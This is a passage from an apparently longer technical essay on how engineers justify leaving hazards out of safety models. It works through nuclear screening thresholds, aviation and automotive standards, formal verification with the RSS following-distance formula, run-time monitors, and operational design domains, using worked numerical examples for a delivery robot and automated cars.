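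Recent figures for fire are harder to reconcile with the idea that its risk was negligible. *Screening of Other External Hazards* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for the AP1000, a modern reactor design, from a 2026 licensing document for two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. For every ten million years of operation, the estimates are about 4 core-damaging accidents caused by failures inside the plant's systems, 2 by flooding, 7 by fire and 9 by earthquakes. Fire and earthquakes together account for 16 of the 22, or 73%.

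Fire may have made up less than a third of the risk in 1975, because the AP1000's designers worked hard to make internal failures rare, which raises the share of everything else. The earthquake figure is also a "penalty", an allowance that plants normally use in place of a detailed earthquake model. Budnitz may still be right about the sequences, since fires and earthquakes are often just other ways to start a sequence that analysts already know, such as a loss of all electrical power. But dropping fires and earthquakes from a model of the AP1000, on the authority of WASH-1400, would leave out most of the estimated risk. Nuclear engineers no longer leave them out. ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), the American standard for these models, has a separate part for each.

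### How nuclear analysts screen today

The NRC's guidance on uncertainty, by Drouin and colleagues, sets out what a plant owner should do about items missing from a risk model. The procedure has roughly five steps:

1. Compare what the model covers with what the decision at hand requires, and list what is missing.
2. Drop items that clearly do not matter, without calculation. An avalanche cannot threaten a plant on flat land.
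3. Drop items that fall below a numerical threshold.
4. For each item that remains, either add it to the model or make a bounding analysis, which replaces a detailed estimate with a deliberately pessimistic one. If even the pessimistic estimate is small, the item can stay out.
5. If an item is still too large to ignore, change the plan. The owner can ask for permission to do less, or add other safeguards, or monitor performance.

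None of these steps applies to an item nobody has thought of, because nobody can bound it. Drouin and colleagues leave these items to other defences, such as safety margins. For the delivery robot, screening can therefore limit the risk from deliberate omissions ($R_d$) but not from unknown ones ($R_u$).

Fiely and colleagues describe the thresholds that step 3 uses for external hazards, such as solar flares and falling satellites. They rely on the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. Under the 2009 edition of the American standard, analysts may drop a hazard in either of two cases:

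- It contributes less than $10^{-6}$ (one in a million) per year to the core damage frequency.
- It occurs less than $10^{-5}$ times per year and, when it does occur, has less than a one-in-ten chance of damaging the core.

The second amounts to much the same as the first, since $10^{-5} \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$. Fiely and colleagues infer that the number was meant to represent 1% of the total risk, because a separate NRC guideline uses a total of $10^{-4}$ per year as the limit for certain changes that owners may request. (The 2022 edition of the standard gathered its scattered screening criteria into a single set, and ASME/ANS describe the changes since then as minimal.)

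The NRC also tells analysts to adjust the threshold to the plant's own baseline risk. If a new design has a core damage frequency of $10^{-6}$ from internal failures, the threshold is 1% of that, or $10^{-8}$. Fiely and colleagues, who all work for the reactor maker Westinghouse, object that this penalises safer plants, because an equally frequent meteorite strike is negligible at an old plant but needs a detailed study at a new one. They would instead compare each hazard with the total risk from all hazards, which would raise the threshold for the AP1000 to $2 \times 10^{-8}$. They would also exclude meteorites wider than 1.5 kilometres at any frequency, because damage to the reactor would add almost nothing to the harm from the impact itself.

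The sliding threshold makes sense if the owner wants to know which hazards dominate at this plant, because a hazard of $10^{-7}$ matters a great deal when the total is $10^{-6}$. A fixed threshold is enough if the owner only has to show that the plant stays below a fixed limit, and in that case Westinghouse has a good argument.

Hazards that are each below a screening threshold can exceed it together, and the meteorites are an example. Fiely and colleagues divide them into 17 classes by size and estimate how often one from each class would land close enough to wreck a plant. The total is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ per year, which is above the stricter threshold, but 16 of the 17 classes are below it individually. An analyst who screened the classes one by one would drop those 16, even though they add up to about $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per year, more than three times the threshold. Fiely and colleagues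 avoid this by adding up all the classes before comparing the total with the threshold.

### Forty small omissions

The same thing can happen with the delivery robot. Its operator wanted no more than 5 injuries per ten million crossings. Suppose the engineers drop any item that contributes no more than 1% of this limit, or 0.05 injuries, and 40 items just qualify:

$$R_d = 40 \times 0.05 = 2.$$

The omissions use up 40% of the limit, even though nobody has broken the screening rule. The engineers had argued that their deliberate omissions added at most 1 injury in total, which left room for 3 from unknown causes, but now there is room for only 2.

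The rule also makes it tempting to divide items up. Suppose that "lights confuse the robot's camera" contributes 4% of the limit, so it has to stay in the model. If someone replaces it with five entries for headlights, billboards, shop windows, low sun and reflections in puddles, and each contributes 0.8%, all five can be left out. This can happen even when the engineers are honest, because a more careful list usually has more items and smaller ones.

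One remedy is to set a single allowance for all omissions together, say 5% of the risk limit, and keep a running total. Splitting an item into five does not change its total, so it no longer makes the item easier to omit. The individual estimates may still be wrong.

Shared causes make that question harder. If all 40 estimates were correct, it would not matter whether the items had a cause in common, because expected injuries simply add up. But a shared cause can easily make many estimates wrong in the same direction. Suppose 20 of the 40 items can injure someone only if the robot's camera misses an object, and the engineers assumed that it misses 1 object in 100. On rainy nights, which account for a tenth of all crossings, it really misses 20 in 100. The average is then

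$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.029,$$

or nearly three times what the engineers assumed. Each of the 20 items now contributes 2.9% of the limit instead of 1%. Together with the other 20, they use $58\% + 20\% = 78\%$ of it. Nobody would discover this by reviewing any single item, since 2.9% still looks small.

The error can be much larger when engineers multiply probabilities. Lewis and colleagues consider an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a hundred. All three happen together one time in a million. But suppose that one failure in ten comes from something that disables all three safeguards at once, as the fire at Browns Ferry might have done. The chance of losing all three is then at least one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the first estimate. In the 1960s a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident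 at between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ per year. According to Bartel, American regulators found this impossibly optimistic and already understood that the large error could come from the difficulty of estimating common causes.

A shared cause can also make sequences that analysts have already dropped important. The WASH-1400 team allowed for common causes in some places, but only in event trees they had kept for other reasons. Lewis and colleagues objected that a common cause might make one of the dropped trees important. Engineers should therefore look for shared causes before they drop anything from the list. For the robot, this could mean going through the list once for rain, once for darkness and once for a lost radio link, and asking each time how many items become more likely.

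### The aviation target and its hundred failures

Aircraft designers face the accumulation problem too, and their regulators dealt with it by assuming a number. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The European certification guidance, AMC 25.1309, explains the derivation. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they aimed for at most one such accident in ten million hours from all systems together. Nobody could check this total until somebody had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 possible failure conditions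 of this kind, and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

If an aircraft has 1,000 such conditions and each is at the limit, the total is $1{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-6}$. This is ten times the target and as high as the historical rate of serious accidents from all causes. To meet the target, each condition would have to stay below $10^{-10}$.

In practice the total is probably lower, because many failure conditions will be well below the limit. But "one in a billion" applies to a single failure condition, so the risk for the whole aircraft also depends on how many conditions there are. The count matters more for a drone with no pilot, because its software has to do things that a pilot would otherwise do, such as noticing other aircraft and choosing where to land in an emergency. Some of these functions can fail catastrophically, so a designer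 who uses the airliner's figure should not assume that the airliner's count of 100 also applies to the drone.

### Road vehicles and the missing driver

Car makers screen hazards by category. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, engineers pair each hazard with a driving situation and give the pair three ratings.

| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal ones |
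| Exposure | E0: the situation is practically incredible | E4: the situation takes up more than 10% of operating time |
| Controllability | C0: people can generally control it | C3: fewer than 90% of people could avoid the harm |

A zero in any row ends the analysis, because the standard then requires no safety level for that combination. Otherwise the engineers look up the rating in a table, which gives the same result as adding the three digits. A sum of 7, 8, 9 or 10 gives safety level A, B, C or D, with D the strictest. A sum of 6 or less gives the lowest rating, quality management only.

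Exposure describes how often the driving situation arises, not how often the fault occurs, which engineers seldom know at this stage. So the method avoids relying on the worst guesses, but the rating still depends on how finely engineers divide situations. "Driving in rain" may take up more than 10% of the time, while "driving in rain, downhill, behind a lorry, at dusk" takes up far less than 1%. An engineer can lower the exposure rating by describing situations in more detail, and the standard warns against doing so. The ratings are also categories, so nobody can add up 40 combinations that each scored 6 to find their total risk.

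Controllability causes the most trouble for autonomous vehicles, because it often depends on a driver. Suppose a fault makes a car push forward while it waits at a pedestrian crossing. An engineer might rate the severity as S3, since the car could kill someone, and the exposure as E2, since cars spend less than 1% of their time in this situation. Nearly every driver already has a foot on the brake and can hold the car, so the controllability is C1. The sum is $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$, which is low enough to leave the hazard out.

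If the same car has no driver, nobody can press the brake. The engineer may still count on pedestrians to jump out of the way, because controllability includes everyone at risk, but a pedestrian a metre from the bumper has little time. A rating of C3 seems right, which makes the sum $3 + 2 + 3 = 8$, or level B. The engineer cannot lower this level by arguing that the car's software will brake, because the ratings must not take into account safety measures inside the system.

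A company that turns an existing car into a driverless one therefore cannot keep the old list of dropped hazards. Every item that is on it because of a C0 or C1 rating needs a new look, and so do many with C2. (The Browns Ferry operators are a nuclear counterpart. Lewis and colleagues thought that WASH-1400 overestimated some risks by giving no credit to people who improvise in an emergency. A car that has lost its driver has lost some of that unrecorded margin as well.)

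### Leveson's objection

Leveson, who developed STPA, objects to dropping any hazard just for seeming unlikely. Analysts often have no sound basis for estimating likelihood, particularly when software or people are involved, and they have to make the estimate early in a project, when they know least about the design. Once they drop a hazard, no one has a reason to look at it again. In STPA, analysts keep a hazard whatever its likelihood and look for a way to prevent or control it.

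Her argument is strongest for software. Engineers can measure how often pumps of a given type wear out and fail, but a mistake in a program is there from the first day and takes effect whenever the right circumstances occur. To estimate how often it will cause harm, engineers have to know how often those circumstances arise, and they can hardly know this if they have not found the mistake. If asked the day before the Tallinn robot crossed on a red light, an engineer would probably have called such a crossing very unlikely, given the fleet's record at that junction.

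Defenders of screening reply that all analysts leave things out, including those who use STPA. Analysts who omit bus passengers from their list of losses have screened them out too, but without writing down a number that a reviewer could dispute. Ranking hazards by severity alone would also put nearly all of them at the top, because almost anything that puts a robot in front of a moving car could kill somebody. Rough probabilities are useful if people treat them as rough. Lewis and colleagues recommended using event trees and fault trees even where data were thin, provided that analysts gave bounds, stated the limits of their knowledge and felt no pressure to quantify what nobody could.

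The reply shows that some screening is unavoidable, but engineers still don't know how likely some of the screened items are. Engineers who leave meteorites out of a robot's model can use astronomers' estimates of how often they fall, and those estimates could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the decision. But engineers can only guess how often the robot's camera will mistake a lit billboard for a green signal, and an error that large in their guess would change the decision. Items like the camera error should stay in the model unless somebody can show that the robot remains safe however often they occur.

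## Leaving out only what is proved not to matter

Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. If engineers can prove that the robot stays safe however often a lit billboard confuses its camera, they can leave the frequency of that confusion out of the model. Such a proof justifies the omission much better than an estimate that the confusion is rare. But to get the proof, engineers usually have to make the machine more cautious.

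### Why a simpler model can be enough

A simpler model of a machine is an over-approximation of a detailed one if it allows every behaviour of the detailed model and perhaps more. The central result of the formal approach is that if the over-approximation never reaches an unsafe state, neither does the detailed model.

The proof is short. Suppose the detailed model could reach an unsafe state. The simpler model allows every behaviour of the detailed one, including the behaviour that leads to that state. But the engineers have already proved that the simpler model never gets there, so the detailed model cannot get there either. In symbols, if $D$ is the set of states that the detailed model can reach, $S$ the set that the simpler model can reach, and $U$ the set of unsafe states, then

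$$D \subseteq S \ \text{ and } \ S \cap U = \emptyset \quad \text{together imply} \quad D \cap U = \emptyset.$$

The toy robot's original model allowed cars only one speed, so it was not an over-approximation of a street. The engineers could instead allow any speed from 0 to 20 metres per second, changing at any moment. No car could then cover more than 90 metres in the 4.5 seconds the robot needs, so the robot is safe in the new model if it waits for a 100-metre gap. The engineers can leave out the driver's mood, the car's engine and the slope of the road, provided that these affect the robot only through the car's speed and never push that speed above 20 metres per second. In general, engineers may drop a factor if they replace it with "any value in this range" and the proof still works.

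*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) applies this to a water tank that must not overflow. A real controller would open and close two valves, but the model leaves them out and includes only the net flow of water. The controller checks the level at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may choose any flow from draining 1 litre per second to filling at $(m - x)/\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the maximum level and $x$ the current one. For example, if a 100-litre tank contains 98 litres and is checked every 4 seconds, the controller may let in up to 0.5 litres per second, which adds at most 2 litres before the next check. The proof covers every controller that stays within this range, regardless of how well it is written.

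The same model also ignores disturbances in the pipes, and this simplification is not an over-approximation. If a surge adds 0.1 litres per second, the tank gains 2.4 litres in 4 seconds and overflows. Engineers could fix the model by letting the flow differ from the chosen one by up to 0.1 litres per second, and lowering the controller's limit to match.

The result holds only for claims that something never happens. It does not extend to claims that something is possible, because the simpler model may allow things that the real robot cannot do. For example, even if the simpler model contains a way for the robot to cross the road within a minute, the real robot may have none.

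### Variables that cannot influence the claim

Sometimes engineers can delete a variable without putting a range in its place. They start with the variables in the safety claim, add every variable that the model uses to update one of those, and repeat this until they find no more. The resulting set is the claim's cone of influence. No variable outside it can affect whether the claim is true in the model, so they can delete the rest.

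For example, the claim might be that the robot's software never selects "go" while the distance sensor reports a car within 70 metres. This claim mentions the software's decision and the sensor reading. The decision also depends on the robot's position, which depends on its speed, so both join the cone. The cone excludes the delivery address, the lock on the lid and the colour of the status light. Mitsch and Platzer rely on two small results of the kind that justify such deletions: a program changes only the variables it writes to, and the truth of a formula depends only on the variables that occur in it.

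This method adds no behaviours to the model, so it doesn't make the robot more cautious. But engineers calculate the cone from the equations they have written. If a hot pizza can fog the distance sensor and no equation connects the two, the cargo's temperature lies outside the cone and the method deletes it. Learned components cause the opposite problem, because every pixel of a camera image can influence a neural network's output. Nearly everything visible from the robot then enters the cone.

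### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that applies over-approximation to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based it on the legal duty to take reasonable care. They claim that a car which follows the rules will never cause an accident, though it may still be in one, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from driving into it.

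The simplest of these rules is not to hit the car in front. The rear car has to keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right\}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake.
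- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time.
- $a_{\text{own}}$ is the least that the rear car brakes afterwards.
- $a_{\text{front}}$ is the most that the front car brakes.

The formula describes the worst case these limits allow, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the distance the front car covers before it stops, which the rear car can also use.

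Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car accelerates by at most 3 metres per second squared during it. The rear car then brakes by at least 4 and the front car by at most 8. At the end of the response time the rear car is driving at 21.5 metres per second, so

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + \frac{21.5^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 43 \text{ metres}.$$

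The model behind this number leaves out tyres, brake temperatures, passengers and the front driver's reasons for braking. These can vary freely as long as both cars' braking stays within the limits. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the rule with KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about moving machines. Their proof covers every controller that chooses only accelerations the rule permits.

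If ice reduces the rear car's own braking to 2 metres per second squared, the third term doubles:

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.375 + \frac{21.5^2}{4} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 101 \text{ metres}.$$

A car that kept only 43 metres would hit the stopped front car at about 15 metres per second, so engineers cannot drop friction and still use the 43 metres. They can drop it if they set the limit on the car's own braking to 2 metres per second squared, but then the car has to keep 101 metres in July as well.

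Ice under both cars is less dangerous than ice under the follower alone. If the front car can also brake at no more than 2 m/s², it takes 100 metres to stop, and the formula gives a following distance of only 26 metres. An engineer who treats friction as a single number for the whole road will miss the worst case. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes how the two cars can have different grip on the same road. The front car brakes on tyre tracks that traffic has cleared of snow, while the follower is slightly to one side of them, on ice.

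### The cost of allowing too much

At 20 metres per second, 101 metres is a five-second gap. Driver-assistance systems typically use simpler rules, such as staying two seconds behind the car in front. Other drivers would keep moving into a five-second gap, and the car would have to drop back each time to restore it.

The following distance needed for safety grows sharply when a proof must cover a wider range of conditions. Koopman and colleagues calculated this distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, under many combinations of braking ability. If the follower has excellent brakes and the leader has poor ones, 1.4 metres is enough. If the follower is on ice and the leader can brake at more than 1g (about 10 metres per second squared), the follower needs 727 metres. A manufacturer that wanted a single proof for all these conditions would have to build a car that always stays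 at least 727 metres behind the car ahead.

They suggest dividing the conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. On an ordinary dry road, with good brakes on both cars, the distance falls to about 40 metres. But the car has to detect which region it is in, and if it classifies an icy road as dry, it will apply the wrong proof.

Over-approximation also produces false alarms, which are accidents that occur in the simpler model but could not occur in the real system. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, expect so many of these for a car in city traffic that verification becomes useless in practice. Engineers would have to examine every reported accident, and if most turn out to be impossible, they may well start to dismiss the possible ones too.

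The extra behaviours also take time to check. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, using a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. Their cruise control system perceives four things: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. Each can be true or false, so the widest model allows 16 combinations at every step. The program explored 7,378 states of this model in about 12 minutes. With added assumptions, such as that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, it explored 2,947 states in about four and a half minutes.

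Twelve minutes is a short wait for a proof with fewer assumptions. But when they modelled a simulated Mars rover, which has more things to perceive, the program ran out of memory until they added assumptions, and then it finished in 51 seconds. Engineers therefore narrow the ranges both to get useful machines and to get any answer at all, and every range they narrow excludes something that might happen.

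### Where the guarantee ends

*Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers often describe the environment separately from the machine to make their assumptions explicit. But the ranges in that description are claims about the world and, like the premises of any proof, can be wrong. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of someone who renames the file for a bouncing-ball proof "car" and runs it again, which still produces a successful proof but doesn't make any car safer.

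The limits in RSS are partly conventions. The rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies and there may be an accident. An infinite limit would remove the problem, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable limits. This is a sensible way to settle who is to blame for a crash, but it is less satisfactory for estimating how many people will get hurt, because a crash that is the front driver's fault still counts towards the residual risk.

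For example, if the front car hits a boulder that falls onto the road, it may stop almost at once. With the figures above, the rear car would then need 68 metres, but it has only 43.

The safe-distance formula itself turned out to need a condition. Koopman and colleagues found that it misses some crashes in which the rear car has the better brakes. The formula compares where the two cars would finally stop, but the rear car can hit the front car even when its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the front car starts braking at 2 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second before braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car gains about 0.6 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.5 before it becomes the slower of the two, so it needs a gap of more than a metre.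 The original proof assumed that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, and Strauss and Mitsch state this as a precondition of their machine-checked version. An engineer who uses the formula without this precondition may get a distance that nobody has proved safe.

The ranges do have one great advantage over the screening that nuclear engineers use. They can cover causes that nobody has thought of, whose likelihood nobody could estimate. The assumption that a car brakes by at least 4 metres per second squared covers worn pads, wet discs, low tyre tread and spilt cargo, such as the slime eels that Koopman and colleagues mention. It also covers cargo that no engineer has imagined, and if the spill leaves the braking above 4, the car is still safe. Ranges can therefore reduce the risk from unknown causes ($R_u$) as well as from deliberate omissions, but only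 for effects that pass through a variable in the model. A model that contained every possible speed of the Tallinn bus would still leave out the passengers who fell inside the bus, if the model's only unsafe state was a collision.

### Checking the assumptions at run time

Engineers can have the machine check some of their assumptions while it operates. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the same written assumptions about the environment for both verification and monitoring. The assumptions determine which behaviours the model checker explores, and a monitor in the running system uses them to detect any behaviour that the model checker left out. The paper's example is a cruise control that crashes if the driver presses both pedals at once. If the engineers assume that no driver does this, their proof succeeds, but a driver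 who does it will still cause a crash.

The later study tested the method in a motorway simulator. It changed the cruise control so that the system no longer overrode the driver, and set out to prove that the car always either returns to a safe situation or brakes. This claim is false if a driver can keep accelerating towards danger, but the model checker accepted it under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. In the simulator, a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The monitor reported the violation of the assumption the moment it happened, and took about half a millisecond on average to process each event.

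The system must also act on the report, and the 2018 paper lists three possible responses: give control to a human, switch to a failsafe system, or reason afresh about whether the situation is safe. None is easy for a delivery robot. A remote operator may need several seconds to understand what is happening, and a failsafe that stops the robot may leave it in the middle of the road. Reasoning afresh also takes time, and it requires a model of the situation, which the old model did not cover.

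ModelPlex derives run-time checks from a verified model. At each step the computer takes two successive measurements and checks whether the model could have led from one to the other. If it could, the proof covers that step; otherwise, the machine takes a fallback action. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback is safe only if the real motion differs from the model by no more than a known amount. Without such a bound, the fallback is only a best effort. Somebody has to assume this bound too, although it can be much wider than the original range.

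In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proof from the model to the program that runs on the machine, and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. Monitors check the remaining assumption, that the physical environment behaves as the model describes, at run time. This approach removes many opportunities for software mistakes, but it cannot remove the delay between a change in the world and the measurement that reveals it.

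On the icy road, the delay matters because a car measures its braking ability only when it brakes. If it is following at 43 metres and first detects the ice when the front car makes an emergency stop, the monitor will correctly report that the assumption has failed, but the car will still crash. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the car could test its brakes from time to time, or slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather without waiting for proof of ice. If the car detects the ice early enough, it can drop back to 101 metres, or stay at 43 metres if the traffic slows to 12 metres per second. Run-time checks are therefore most useful for assumptions that fail gradually or give some warning, and are little help against the boulder.

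### Choosing which variables to include

All of this assumes that engineers know which variables to give ranges to. Formal verification had its classic successes in areas such as computer hardware, where the boundary between the system and its environment was well defined. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this boundary can be well defined for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to define all the variables, let alone their possible values.

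They propose that engineers work backwards from the safety claim to find the weakest assumptions about the environment under which it holds. The system must also be able to monitor these assumptions efficiently as it runs, so engineers may have to accept stronger ones that are easier to monitor. In their 2017 revision of the paper, they reported that researchers could extract such assumptions in simple cases.

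The 43-metre following distance can be safe even if the rear car cannot brake at 4 metres per second squared. When both cars are on ice, for example, braking at 2 is enough if the front car can do no better. The weakest assumption that keeps the distance safe is therefore about the two cars together, and it would cover many icy roads that the original assumption excludes. But the rear car cannot measure the grip under the front car's tyres, so engineers have to set a separate limit for each car. Even then, the rear car cannot detect that the front car is able to brake harder than 8 until it does so.

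Working backwards from the safety claim is still a better way to find variables than listing everything that varies on a street. An engineer who asks what could lengthen a stopping distance will look at braking and response time, and can ignore the shop windows. The search can go wrong if the claim is too narrow or if something affects the car in a way the engineer has not considered.

### World models for AI in general

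*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from cars and water tanks to AI systems in general. Each system would have a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the world model. Under the paper's definition, the world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and over-approximate them where feasible.

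Seshia is one of the paper's 17 authors, despite his earlier doubts about city traffic. Those doubts are compatible with the paper if "relevant to the specification" excludes most of the world. It does for the rule on following distance, because everything relevant acts through a few speeds and accelerations. A specification that the system never harms anyone excludes very little. If the model allows a wide enough range of driver reactions to a delivery robot, the robot would probably have to stay on the pavement. If the engineers narrow the range, they have to argue that it still includes every relevant reaction, which is again a claim of completeness.

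Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics of modelling that testing also depends on assumptions. A million miles without an accident is good evidence about the next million only if conditions stay the same, and human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them. This is a fair point, and a written world model at least gives reviewers something to dispute. But showing that testing has the same weakness does not show that anyone can write a world model good enough for a broad claim.

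They also allow weaker guarantees. The verifier may give an upper limit on the probability that an AI system violates the specification, instead of proving that it never does, and it may use several world models, or a probability distribution over them, instead of one. For cars, Koopman and colleagues had already argued against running probabilities through the RSS equations, because this could lose much of the benefit of having a proof. They also objected to calling a limit the worst case when it holds only most of the time, which "simply buries the problem". Their solution keeps the proofs strict and leaves the uncertainty in the choice of region, where people can see it. This seems better for a machine that can measure its surroundings well enough to choose the region. A probabilistic guarantee may be the only kind available for a more general system, but engineers need to know the probabilities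 to give one. They did not know them for the billboard and the camera, so they turned to proof.

The formal approach is therefore strongest where all the danger depends on a few measurable quantities and the machine can still do its job at their worst values. The delivery robot does not meet the second condition on ice. It could allow for the longest possible slide by stopping several metres before every kerb, but it would then have to start each crossing from there, take longer to cross and wait for gaps in traffic that a busy street seldom offers, so its operator is better off keeping it indoors when there is ice.

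## Excluding conditions in which the system will not operate

A safety model can leave out any condition that the system will never meet. If the operator keeps its robots indoors on icy days, the engineers do not have to work out how far a robot slides on ice. A shuttle that runs only on one campus, in daylight and at 20 km/h, needs a much smaller model than a car that can go anywhere.

A restriction can also remove hazards that nobody has thought of. Suppose snow can interfere with a delivery robot in twenty ways, of which the engineers have listed twelve. If the robot never goes out in snow, the other eight cannot hurt anyone either. The restriction therefore lowers the risk from unknown causes ($R_u$) as well as known ones. Restrictions also make proofs easier, because engineers can assume better braking for a car that never drives on ice, and so allow a shorter following distance. These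 benefits depend on the system actually staying out of the excluded conditions.

### Writing an operational design domain

ISO 34503, the standard for specifying an ODD, sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as types of road, lanes, signs, junctions and the road surface. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The ODD can include a condition, exclude it, or include it only if another condition is met. Its boundaries have to be objective, so the delivery robot's ODD should use an entry such as "air temperature below 3 °C" rather than "bad weather".

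The standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of the usual scale of driving automation. At level 3, a person in the driving seat has to take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the system has to operate without relying on a person to take over.

An ODD is a specification of the machine, and the street may not match it. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything that happens where the vehicle operates, and therefore calls for a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its ODD. So each exclusion gives the engineers two new tasks: the system has to detect the excluded condition, and it has to do something safe once the condition is there. For the robot, four exclusions might look like this:

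| Excluded condition | How to detect it | What the robot does if it appears mid-journey |
|---|---|---|
| Railway crossing | Map, before departure | Turns back |
| Air below 3 °C | Forecast and thermometer | Finishes its crossing and waits on the pavement |
| Heavy rain | Rain sensor, on the way | The same, but perhaps late |
| Cars above 50 km/h | Distance sensor, once a car is in range | May already be in the road |

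The last row does not really belong in an ODD. The operator can keep its robots away from railways, but it cannot control whether drivers near them speed, so the engineers have to put speeding back into the model.

Even a good detector leaves some risk, but an engineer who deletes ice from the model because the ODD excludes it has assumed that the temperature rule prevents every icy crossing. Suppose that 1 crossing in 100 would be icy if the robots went out in all weather, and that 1 icy crossing in 1,000 would injure somebody. Without the rule, ten million crossings would cause 100 injuries. If the rule prevents 95% of the icy crossings, 5 injuries remain, which is the operator's entire limit. To get down to 0.05 injuries, the level at which the engineers dropped small items from their list, the rule has to prevent 99.95%.

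### Heavy rain on a motorway

According to Shakeri (2024), Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, a level 3 system, drives at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on German motorways. It needs at least two lanes and visible lane markings, does not work in tunnels, and hands control back to the driver in heavy rain.

Feichtinger (2023), in *Pioneering Challenging Rain Conditions for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, classifies rain above 7.5 millimetres per hour as heavy and rain between 2.5 and 7.5 as moderate. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping on motorways, leaves it to the manufacturer to state the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer must also describe how the system detects weather that shortens the range of its sensors, and an approval authority assesses that description.

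The car therefore has to measure the rain itself, and a rate in millimetres per hour is hard for it to measure. A weather station collects rain in a stationary gauge, but a moving car has to infer the rate from a windscreen sensor or from the quality of its camera images, and spray from a lorry can look much like a downpour. ISO 34503 explains how to specify a rainfall limit but does not set requirements for monitoring it. A British guide to the standard, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, adds examples of how to describe rainfall in space and time, and offers some support for monitoring.

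It may be better to set the limit on the car's detection range than on the rainfall. Under the United Nations regulation, a system with a top speed of 60 km/h has to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. If rain cuts this range, the system has to respond, for example by slowing down or handing over control. A limit on range also covers fog and dirt, and needs no rain gauge. But on an empty road there is nothing to detect at 46 metres, so the system may be slow to detect that its range has shrunk.

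Suppose the car is driving at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) when heavy rain starts, and the system detects it. The regulation sets out what follows:

1. The system immediately requests that the driver take over.
2. Within 4 seconds it makes the warning more urgent.
3. If the driver still does not respond, it starts to bring the car to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.
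4. It aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, with the hazard lights on.

If the car keeps its speed until it brakes, this takes about 14 seconds and 200 metres. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, it takes 19 seconds and about 525 metres. The system may slow down earlier, which helps. But if it needs 30 seconds to distinguish rain from spray, the car will drive in heavy rain for about 44 seconds even at the lower speed. The engineers therefore still have to model the car's behaviour in heavy rain, though only for short periods.

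Stopping is also a hazard. A system limited to 60 km/h is not required to be able to change lanes, so it may stop in a motorway lane in heavy rain, when drivers behind it can hardly see. All other cars with the same system on that stretch of road may stop at about the same time.

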